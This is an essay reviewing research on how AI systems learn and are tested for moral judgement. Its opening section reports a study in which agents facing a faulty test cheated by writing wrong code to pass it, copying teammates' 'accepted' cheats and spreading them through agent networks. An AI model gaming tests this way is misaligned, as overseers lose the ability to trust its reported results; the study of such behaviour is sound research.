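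In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) investigated why this kind of cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. They typically cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In most conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. The table combines results from several experiments, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

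| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat | 64% |
| An unmarked cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

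Vaid suggests that agents took the word "accepted" as permission, and that they also found in the record a method that worked when honest code kept failing. The label clearly mattered, since changing it changed how many agents copied the same cheat. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

In Heyes's terms, the agents learned a technique from their teammates and took the label as a sign of what the group would tolerate. But in most of the experiments, the label came from a simple automatic check that had no norms to convey. A student's frown reflects a standard that the student holds, whereas a signal that looks like approval in a society of machines may not express anyone's judgement.

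Machines can also teach restraint. Vaid placed one persistently cheating agent and 64 honest agents in networks of 256. After three rounds, 30% of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Earlier training also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

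None of this amounts to an upbringing, because the models' weights stayed fixed. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 7 points (39% against 32%). The experiments also measured the agents' actions, not their moral judgments, and an agent may cheat while judging that it shouldn't. The agents had all learned from human writing, so they weren't the isolated colony that would test sentimentalism.

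A society of machines may also contain less variety than a human one. A child who hears a bad idea from one adult will probably hear a better one from another, but 256 copies of one model have the same weaknesses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong because of its situation, others are likely to do so too. It recommends monitoring them with different models, ideally from different families. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic suggests that machines may come to interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with machines, which could make the problem common.

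### Text and ratings in place of company

Language models learn about morality mostly from text and from people's ratings of their answers. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) calls methods like these "bottom-up" because the system infers people's moral preferences without being given explicit rules. Heyes would presumably count much of this as learning from people. The text contains many complaints, apologies and judgments, and raters reveal their norms when they prefer one answer to another.

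The great advantage of text over the student house is that it describes far more lives than four students could, although people who write a lot are overrepresented. Its main disadvantage is that the learner can't act and see what happens. A model can read a thousand stories about broken promises, but it can't break a promise to someone and then have to keep living with them. Raters do respond to what the model produces, but they often aren't the people its advice would affect.

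Learning from text is closer to learning from a social environment than it seems, because predicting the next line of a story often requires predicting what a character will do. Railton compares moral learning to how language systems learn grammar from large amounts of text. But a model that learns only from text never learns how people would respond to the model itself.

Ratings may also discourage the independence that Railton values. Vaid cites research showing that models tend to agree with their users' views, and links this to training them to produce what evaluators prefer. A child praised only for agreeing with her parents would be unlikely to become vegetarian. This problem comes more from how people use ratings than from ratings themselves, since developers can tell raters to reward well-founded disagreement.

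Researchers could test what an agent learns from living with others by training two copies of a model. One copy would live in a shared house, and the other would be trained on a full written record of the first copy's stay. The researchers would then give both copies disputes that neither had encountered before. If both handled the disputes equally well, living in the house would have taught the first copy nothing that it couldn't have learned by reading.

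### The robot and the bread

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, the philosopher Graff (2024) doubts that examples could make a machine reliably moral. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that a learner can continue any finite set of examples in endlessly many ways. People usually continue them in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a *form of life*, which includes their biology, their upbringing, and their sense of what resembles what, what is outrageous and what counts as a rebuke. When an adult tells a child that hitting was wrong, the adult's tone of voice and the question "How would you feel?" guide her to the right lesson, whereas a neural network, according to Graff, gets only a label.

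Graff imagines a robot that looks after a man who mustn't eat gluten but sometimes forgets. From examples, it learns to step in when he tries to order bread. When gluten-free bread appears in the shops, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned to react to the shape of the food and not to the danger. Graff compares this to image classifiers that correctly label a picture of a panda, but label it a gibbon after a change that makes no meaningful difference to a human viewer.

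More training examples helped with images and language, but Graff argues that a moral situation is much harder to turn into an example than a picture is, because it can involve several senses and the memories that people share. New technology also keeps creating situations that earlier examples don't cover. The point about memories is a good objection to training on labelled cases, but it supports giving the machine a social life. An android that had lived with the man for a year would share some of his memories, and he could tell it that the new bread was safe.

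Graff also says that people can't reason with a network that makes a moral mistake and can only retrain it. This fits image classifiers much better than language models. A user can explain to a language model why its answer was wrong, ask it to imagine the patient's point of view, and get a different answer. Graff could reply that people judge whether someone has understood a correction partly by tone and gesture, and that these signs mean little coming from a machine. That seems right, since a model trained on human conversation can easily write "I see your point" without having seen it. But a con artist, who shares everyone else's form of life, can also say it in a sincere tone without meaning it. In both cases, what they do next is better evidence. The robot's owners could offer the man gluten-free bread and then a soup thickened with wheat flour, and see which one the robot objects to.

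Graff accepts that a machine could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but he objects that nobody could reliably predict this in advance. His objection is therefore mainly about when to trust a machine, and the android might still learn what May expects it to. Graff would allow machines to make some moral decisions in public life, such as dividing scarce medical resources after a disaster, where many countries already use checklists and personal relationships shouldn't count. The android's years in the student house might not help much with those decisions.

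## Neural networks trained to predict human moral judgements

Graff's robot learned, from examples that people had labelled, when to step in. Researchers have trained real networks in much the same way, but to predict people's verdicts rather than act on them. Such a network takes a description of a situation, such as ignoring a phone call from the boss during a meeting, and predicts the verdict people would give. Researchers train it on thousands or millions of situations paired with human verdicts, then test it on situations that weren't in the training data.

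These networks have no built-in moral faculty, so their successes give May's proposal some support. But people supply every moral judgement the networks learn from, while May's android would get only the judgements its neighbours happened to express.

### Whom the car should hit

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. It has collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 12.5 million of these decisions, in which an empty car had to hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other. They wanted a model of the players' choices that was accurate but simple enough to interpret.

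Their readable models give each side of the road a value:

v = Σᵢ uᵢlᵢ + Σₘ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is 1 if character i is on that side and 0 if not, and uᵢ is how much players value that character. Each fₘ is 1 if a certain principle applies to that side, and λₘ is the weight of the principle. One principle counts against saving pedestrians if the car has to swerve to do it, and another counts against those who are crossing illegally. If L and R are the values of the two sides, the probability that a player saves the left side is

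P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

When the left side is worth 1 more than the right, this comes to about 73%.

The neural network received the same information encoded as 42 numbers: 20 for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. It had no preset rules for combining them. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted decisions that were not in its training data.

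| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| People count equally, and so do animals, but the two can differ | 63.0% |
| Each kind of character has its own value | 73.2% |
| The same, plus the two principles | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |
| The two principles, plus six types of dilemma | 77.1% |

No model could get close to 100% accuracy, because players disagreed with one another. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used the network to estimate how well any model could do, and looked for dilemmas where the network beat the readable model with two principles. In one of these, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of players saved the woman. The readable model predicted 41%, because it penalised her both for crossing illegally and for being in the car's path,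 but the network predicted 80%. Players seem to give these considerations much less weight when choosing between a human and an animal, or between an old person and a child.

Agrawal and colleagues then added the type of dilemma to the readable model, which made it nearly as accurate as the network. The remaining errors suggested further refinements. For example, players were less willing to save humans from the car when all the humans were criminals. A psychologist with a few hundred participants would probably have missed these patterns, because the network outperformed the readable models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions.

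The network in effect sorted dilemmas into types that had not been labelled for it, which is a little like rule categorisation. But it could not have learned that a cat is an animal or that cars kill people, because its only data were 42 numbers and a record of what players chose.

Language models can now answer such dilemmas without training on the players' decisions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations and reports that their distance from human preferences shrinks as they get larger, roughly in proportion to size to the power of −0.10. On this trend, making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes a model about a thousand times larger. Models can also exaggerate human preferences. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4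 scored above 0.9 on a measure of preference for one sort of character over another, while people scored about 0.6.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a network that produces moral judgements about everyday situations described in ordinary English. They started with a Google language model that had 11 billion adjustable connections and further training on common-sense questions. It could therefore predict some consequences of actions, such as what happens to a child who pokes a coin into an electric socket. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks.

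Delphi matched the human verdict on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3, the leading language model when the project began, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with some examples in its prompt. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The comparison favours Delphi because it had learned from the same bank that supplied the test questions, including its phrasing and its contributors' tastes.

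Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or fewer than 2,000. It can't have learned most of what people think about friendship, lawnmowers and funerals from so few. It must have learned much of what it needed from its earlier training on text, and mainly learned from the labels how to express that knowledge as a verdict.

Delphi also handled added details fairly well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this sort. When they added a detail that changed people's verdicts, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and by the right amount about three quarters of the time.

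Delphi's other answers show that it learned more than morality. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Jiang and colleagues included manners and prudence on purpose, because they accept research that denies any coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. Delphi's accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts approval in general. Its training didn't require it to learn the distinction that a child draws when she recognises that the teacher could permit pyjamas but not hitting.

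Some of Delphi's failures are more serious. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of these statements, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. The overall figure fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have", so the original answers may partly have reflected how the world treats poor people. Delphi was also unreliable about norms outside the United States. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

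### When a rule may be broken

A network can learn that jumping a queue is wrong without learning when it is acceptable. To test this, *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 cases about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a certain summer camp. The researchers invented the third rule and its purpose, which was to protect children in a nearby art tent from either splashes or noise.

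People readily made exceptions, but not in every case. Only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip the queue, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar do so. At the camp, 70% would let a child cannonball to escape a bee. When the purpose of the rule was to keep the art dry, 32% would excuse a child who was too small to make much noise but still made a big splash.

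Delphi did no better than chance, with an F1 score of 48.5 out of 100 compared with 49.4 for random guessing. F1 penalises a system for giving the same answer every time. In about 98% of its mistakes, Delphi applied the rule when most people would have broken it. It had looked more flexible in the bear examples.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a language model a series of questions before asking for its verdict. The questions followed a psychological theory that people consider what a rule is for, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. This raised the score of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, from 54 to 64. Without the questions, InstructGPT usually quoted the rule and ignored the unusual circumstances. In one case, it answered that children could not cannonball into a pool, even though there was no art class that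 day for them to disturb.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, had the language model do less. In work they first released in 2023, GPT-4 read each story and supplied values for features that psychological theories pick out as morally relevant, and a simple formula turned these into a verdict. In the property cases, for instance, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's house. The formula for the probability that people will find this acceptable is

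p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

The cost is the price of undoing the damage, β is the number of dollars offered that it takes to outweigh each dollar of damage, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes. As an example with invented numbers, let β be 2 and γ be 0.005. If the stranger offers $1,000, p is about 95% when repairs would cost $200 and about 27% when they would cost $600. The idea is that Hank could share the money, so his neighbour might well have agreed if asked.

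In the table, the average error is the gap between the predicted probability that people would accept the act and the proportion who did.

| Method | F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 54 | 0.38 |
| InstructGPT with the questions | 64 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with the questions | 67 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 supplies the features, a formula gives the verdict | 84 | 0.11 |
| People supply the features, a formula gives the verdict | 88 | 0.08 |

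The questions that had helped InstructGPT made GPT-4 worse, so imitating a theory of human thought doesn't always help. The formula barely improved GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, but it was much more accurate than GPT-4 alone at predicting how divided people would be. This may be partly because the formula was fitted to human answers and GPT-4 alone was not.

A second experiment showed a larger difference. In its scenario, some fishermen want to use a powerful new hook, which does no harm if one person uses it but would wipe out the fish if everyone interested did. GPT-4 alone got half the verdicts right. When GPT-4 only estimated what would happen if everyone used the hook, and a formula produced the verdicts from there, all of them were right.

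Later work supports this division of labour, at least for some models. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) found that language models choosing directly between three verdicts generally matched people only 44% to 46% of the time. The paper recommends extracting structured features first, as Kwon and colleagues did.

### How closely models now match people

By 2026, ordinary language models agreed with people about as often as specialised systems once had. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people answer each of 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88% to 89% of them, although they often gave different moral grounds. The people agreed with one another 88% of the time. This doesn't quite show that the models did as well as people, since it is easier to agree with a majority than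 with one other person.

A majority verdict also doesn't show how many people dissented. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared whole distributions of opinion. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas, each with about 32 human judgements, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One dilemma concerns someone who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate degree but has two children to support. Because models train on Reddit, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum.

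Each model then answered each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. On average, the proportion of answers that excused the narrator differed from the human proportion by 25 percentage points for the best single models, and by 22 for a group of different models. The proportions were close when people agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points. If half of the people excused the narrator, a typical model might do so in 84% of its answers, or in 16%.

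The models could produce the missing verdicts when prompted. Before each answer, Russo and colleagues gave the model a few values drawn at random, weighted by how often people mention them when discussing that topic. The gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

The original gap wasn't obviously a moral failing. A sensible friend who heard about the graduate degree 32 times would give the same advice each time, and nobody would fault her for not reproducing the range of opinion on Reddit. The gap matters if researchers want to use a model in place of a survey, or if millions of people take its advice on questions that divide them. Models can also be lopsided in opposite directions. In a study of similar dilemmas that MINT Research describes, Llama 2 blamed the narrator 79% of the time, while a Claude Haiku model cleared the narrator 87% of the time. Newer models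 may well be more balanced.

### Where the verdicts came from

General methods of learning can produce mostly ordinary verdicts on a huge range of cases, which is encouraging for May's android. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the networks. It looked for the kinds of moral concern that Haidt and others distinguish, such as care, fairness and loyalty. It reports that models represent these as separate directions, that the directions emerge while the models are still only learning to predict text, and that altering one changes a model's moral behaviour. The models apparently learned the divisions between these concerns from how people write, though people may be born prepared for them, as Haidt and Joseph think.

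The results provide much less evidence about theory of mind, outcome evaluation and rule categorisation. Agrawal and colleagues' network predicted players' choices better than any of the readable models, without access to anyone's beliefs or intentions. Delphi's accuracy doesn't show whether it worked out the consequences when it judged it acceptable to kill a bear to save a child, or had learned that "to save a child" usually goes with approval.

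*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models reach human verdicts by inferring mental states as people do. The experiment used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either reports it or keeps quiet. Like people, five language models generally rated the doctor's character more highly if he reported it. But people's average rating of his wish to help others hardly changed when he reported the fraud, while the models' ratings rose by between 0.65 and 3.5 points on a six-point scale. People also thought the doctor was more hostile towards colleagues if he reported the fraud, while the models mostly didn't rate him as more hostile.

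Kwon and colleagues' method comes closest to testing May's capacities, because it has to compute its verdict from the features. When their formula predicts that people will object to the fishing hook, it relies partly on an estimate of the outcome. But the numbers that convert costs and benefits into acceptability are derived from human verdicts. A machine that could calculate the cost of a broken window but had never learned how people judge window-breaking would have no way to set β.

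The Moral Machine results give a rough idea of how well a machine could do without learning from human judgements. A model that simply counts characters, a crude form of impartial outcome evaluation, predicted 57% of decisions, little better than chance. This is partly because many of the dilemmas put equal numbers on each side. But most of the improvement over this model came from learning how much players valued a doctor, a criminal or a dog, which could be learned only from the players' own choices.

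How a learner judges similarity also affects how well it learns human values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, simulated agents that repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on how people had rated it. The agents used similarity to guess the value of actions they hadn't tried. An agent that lost points for stealing sweets might avoid stealing money if it judged the two to be similar. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned faster and chose fewer bad actions while learning.

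This gives some support to Graff's view that people draw the same lesson from an example because they share a sense of what resembles what. It also suggests that an android could acquire enough of that sense to be useful. However, people may find stealing sweets and stealing money similar partly because both are wrong. If so, an agent that starts with human similarity judgements has already been given some morality.

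### Predicting a verdict and making one

Delphi's critics worried that it predicts moral judgements without making any, much as an anthropologist could learn to predict which thefts the Mbuti will condemn without condemning any of them herself. Delphi's output "it's wrong" seems to mean only that the people whose judgements make up the Norm Bank would probably say so. If those judgements had come from Victorian England, Delphi might have labelled caning schoolchildren acceptable, and its accuracy could have been just as high.

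In *Morality first?*, the philosopher Sharadin (2024) argues that a language model trained on human feedback can be "taught whatever we want it to think about morality". He compares a machine that weighs objects with one that can be given any opinion about how heavy they are. Only the first could show that everybody had been wrong about an object's weight.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that Delphi describes what people think rather than prescribing moral truth, and that it isn't fit to be an authority on how to live. This reply is fair as long as people treat Delphi's answers as survey results. But other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions, and Jiang and colleagues used it to pick more wholesome sentences for stories. In both cases, somebody has decided that a system should do what the Norm Bank's contributors would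 approve of, and has used a prediction of their approval in place of a moral judgement.

Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that people could discover moral principles by studying verdicts on many cases. Rawls later added that the principles must also be able to correct the verdicts. Jiang and colleagues imitated this with a hybrid system that compares Delphi's answers about an act, its parts and several paraphrases with ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and selects the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid system was somewhat better than Delphi alone at questions about acts such as genocide for the greater good, and slightly worse on the Norm Bank. It can correct the crowd's verdicts only through the ten rules, which the researchers took from another philosopher.

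Sharadin's comparison is also a little too harsh, because a network can be more reliable than the people who taught it. Suppose three people label each case, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. The majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so a network that learns the majority's pattern will do better than any of the three. Taking the majority reduces careless errors but doesn't correct a shared prejudice, because people who share it make the same mistakes.

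A rationalist can add that children also depend on other people's verdicts, and that nobody has an instrument for measuring right and wrong. By May's standard, a boy from the feuding clan makes real moral judgements even though he learned them from his relatives. So learning its verdicts from others doesn't show that Delphi isn't making judgements.

A better reason for denying that Delphi makes judgements is that it was trained only to predict what most people would say, so its answer is wrong whenever most people disagree with it. A girl from a meat-eating family who says that eating meat is wrong hasn't necessarily made a mistake if most people disagree with her, and she may go on refusing to eat it. Delphi also lacks the goals and behaviour that May thinks full-fledged moral judgement probably requires.

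General language models are harder to classify, because developers don't train them only to predict opinion. A researcher could ask a model what most people would say about an act and, separately, whether the act is wrong. If the two answers never differed, even on questions where majorities have often been wrong, there would be reason to suspect that the model was only predicting opinion.

But when a model's answers differ from people's, a test that scores agreement with people will lower the model's score. Kwon and colleagues found a small example of such a difference. GPT-4's estimates of what would happen to the fish matched the researchers' figures exactly, while people expected harm before the number of fishermen reached the harmful level. The formula predicted people's verdicts better with people's own estimates than with GPT-4's. An android that foresaw consequences more accurately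 than the people around it would sometimes disagree with them for that reason, and it would then score lower on every benchmark described here.

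## Telling moral competence from good answers

A test of moral competence has to measure something besides agreement with people's verdicts. Julia Haas, May and their co-authors discuss how to design one in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). UAB Reporter quotes them as saying that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

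Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide who gets a donated kidney, and the model chose well in a thousand past cases. If it did so because it responded to medical need and the chance of survival, it will probably choose well in the next case, but that prediction is less certain if it did so because the past cases resembled ones in its training text.

People already tend to trust what models tell them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that people rated a language model's moral explanations above other people's, though they concede that their task may have been too simple. May told UAB Reporter that research like this has led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise, which "assumes more than plausible-sounding advice".

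### What the roadmap asks for

A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* calls the "facsimile problem". Models' training data includes the standard tests of moral psychology and the published commentary on them. Haas and her co-authors therefore want new questions, designed so that a model can't succeed by predicting what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Few people have a ready opinion about such a case. The most similar familiar cases involve incest, so a system that relied on resemblance might condemn the family, even though artificial insemination doesn't require relatives to have sex.

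The roadmap also warns that models are brittle. In one case it cites, researchers got opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether the model chose from a list or replied briefly in its own words. A tester should therefore present each scenario in several wordings and formats.

Moral questions also involve many interacting considerations. The roadmap recommends questions with parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. Suppose a mother reads her teenage son's diary. It matters whether he has stopped eating and whether he left the diary open for her with a note, but not whether the diary is blue. If a tester makes four changes that should alter the verdict and four that shouldn't, a model that never changes its verdict gets half of them right, and so does a model that always changes it. The tester therefore has to count both the changes a model misses and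 the ones it makes wrongly. Testing combinations takes a lot of work, because ten details that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 versions of the story.

The remaining difficulty is that moral norms differ between cultures, and UAB Reporter says no clever test can solve it.

May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it. He also says that researchers lack tests for this capacity, so his view of current systems can't rest on failed tests. Brittle answers are some evidence that these systems lack competence. Apart from that, the roadmap supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown them to be competent.

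### Facts that matter among facts that don't

Someone who writes a moral dilemma has already done some of the moral thinking by leaving out irrelevant details, using words like "steal" and "save", and asking what somebody should do. In ordinary life, a person who passes someone lying injured in the street has to notice that the injury matters, unlike details such as the colour of the injured person's coat.

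Kilov and colleagues tested how well language models analyse moral cases. In their first experiment, six models and a group of lay people analysed 12 published cases, such as that of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. For each case, they listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs, without being told which came from a model. The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. This time professional philosophers also wrote analyses, and there were 586 judges.

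The statistical model behind the results gives each system a score β relative to the lay writers. The probability that a judge prefers the system's answer to a lay person's is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table applies this formula to the published scores for picking out the relevant features. A dash means the difference from lay people was not statistically significant.

| System | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
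|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people on the new cases, and none did better. The differences are modest, since even the worst model would win four comparisons in ten. The comparison also favored the lay people, because the researchers entered only the best of the four to six human answers to each case. Once the models had listed some features, none differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons for them or reaching a conclusion.

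Kilov and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the irrelevant details. But the second set of cases was also new to the models, while the first may have been in their training data, and most of the judges for the second set lived in Britain instead of North America. Using the same 12 stories with and without the irrelevant details would have separated these explanations. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any question. Philosophers may have no special skill at this, or lay judges may not reward the skill they have.

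Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed the wider literature in *Beyond Verdicts* and similarly concluded that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements, and may miss the reasoning that real decisions require.

### Marking the reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *MoReBench* to grade the reasoning itself. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI agent has to make the decision, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (would badly damage an answer) to +3 (essential). A language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

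The main results concern "thinking traces", the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. For models such as GPT-5, developers usually release only a summary of this text. Averaged over 14 models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only about half of the rest. The models did worst at explaining how competing considerations relate to one another, at 48%. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect the point that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves with the point that they may then play worse in the next tournament.

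These scores look poor, but it is hard to say what a good score would be. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, Chiu and colleagues had experts write short analyses of 30 dilemmas. The high-quality analyses scored 0.53 out of 1 when they argued for one answer and 0.55 when they argued for the other. The small difference is reassuring about bias, but the scores also suggest that a good 500-word analysis by a trained philosopher will miss nearly half the marks.

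Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark made models look worse than they are, because the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays. Zhu and Lazar had the models write lists too, and measured how much of each human list the model's list covered. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's list | Score for the model's essay |
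|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The models evidently know most of what the philosophers thought relevant. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing relevant considerations can't take much moral skill. A model can list everything that might matter, but to write an essay it has to select considerations and connect them, and the small models fell well behind on the essays.

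Zhu and Lazar also criticized the criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include. GPT-5.4, applying a strict standard, judged that 44% of the published criteria broke this rule, often by demanding a particular phrasing or combining two requirements. GPT-5.4 rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

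Much of that rise was bound to happen, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Two of the models being marked had also helped to revise the mark scheme. The result shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the philosophers had phrased their criteria, so they are weak evidence that models reason badly. The new scores aren't strong evidence that models reason well either, because Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Such high, similar scores could mean that the models all reason well or that the revised criteria are too easy to meet.

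The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists across 100 dilemmas. Most of the surplus was advice on framing the problem and taking practical steps, where the models made 2,559 points and the philosophers made 542. The two groups were about even on consequences, harms and benefits, but the models mentioned deception more often, with 185 unique points to the philosophers' 23. Zhu and Lazar accept that these results don't settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right reasons.

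### Reasons that sound mature

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have mainly learned what good moral reasoning sounds like. They gave 13 models six dilemmas and had other language models assign each of the more than 600 answers to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through respect for social rules, to abstract principles.

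The models' answers fell in the two highest stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17 out of 6. The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma, and asking them to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to training that rewards talk of rights, dignity and universal principles.

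The explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence would also fit a competent reasoner. A philosophy lecturer would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't conclude that she was only imitating moral reasoning. There is also no reason to expect a machine that learns from adults' writing to pass through the same stages as a child.

A mismatch between reasons and choices would be more informative. Kasat and colleagues report that some models, especially mid-sized ones, gave high-stage reasons for choices that better fitted a lower stage. But Kohlberg classified people by their reasons and allowed that two people at the same stage could choose differently, so a choice doesn't clearly belong to one stage. As with the reasons models gave for their trolley verdicts, a cleaner test would be to change the fact a model cites and see whether its choice changes.

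### Picnics, foul smells and old conversations

Other researchers have changed morally irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. They drew on experiments on people, such as one suggesting that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell.

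Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by about 30 percentage points on average. But for every model, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. So most of Llama's drop came from having any irrelevant story before the question, which suggests confusion more than a bad mood.

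Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, got a much more favourable result from eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 1,000 cases and asked each model to list the morally relevant features. They then asked again after adding one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, some irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. A separate program converted each feature into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to calculate how similar the two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to unrelated cases had an average similarity of about 0.61. Answers to the same case with and without the added material averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, often scored no higher than the average for unrelated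 cases.

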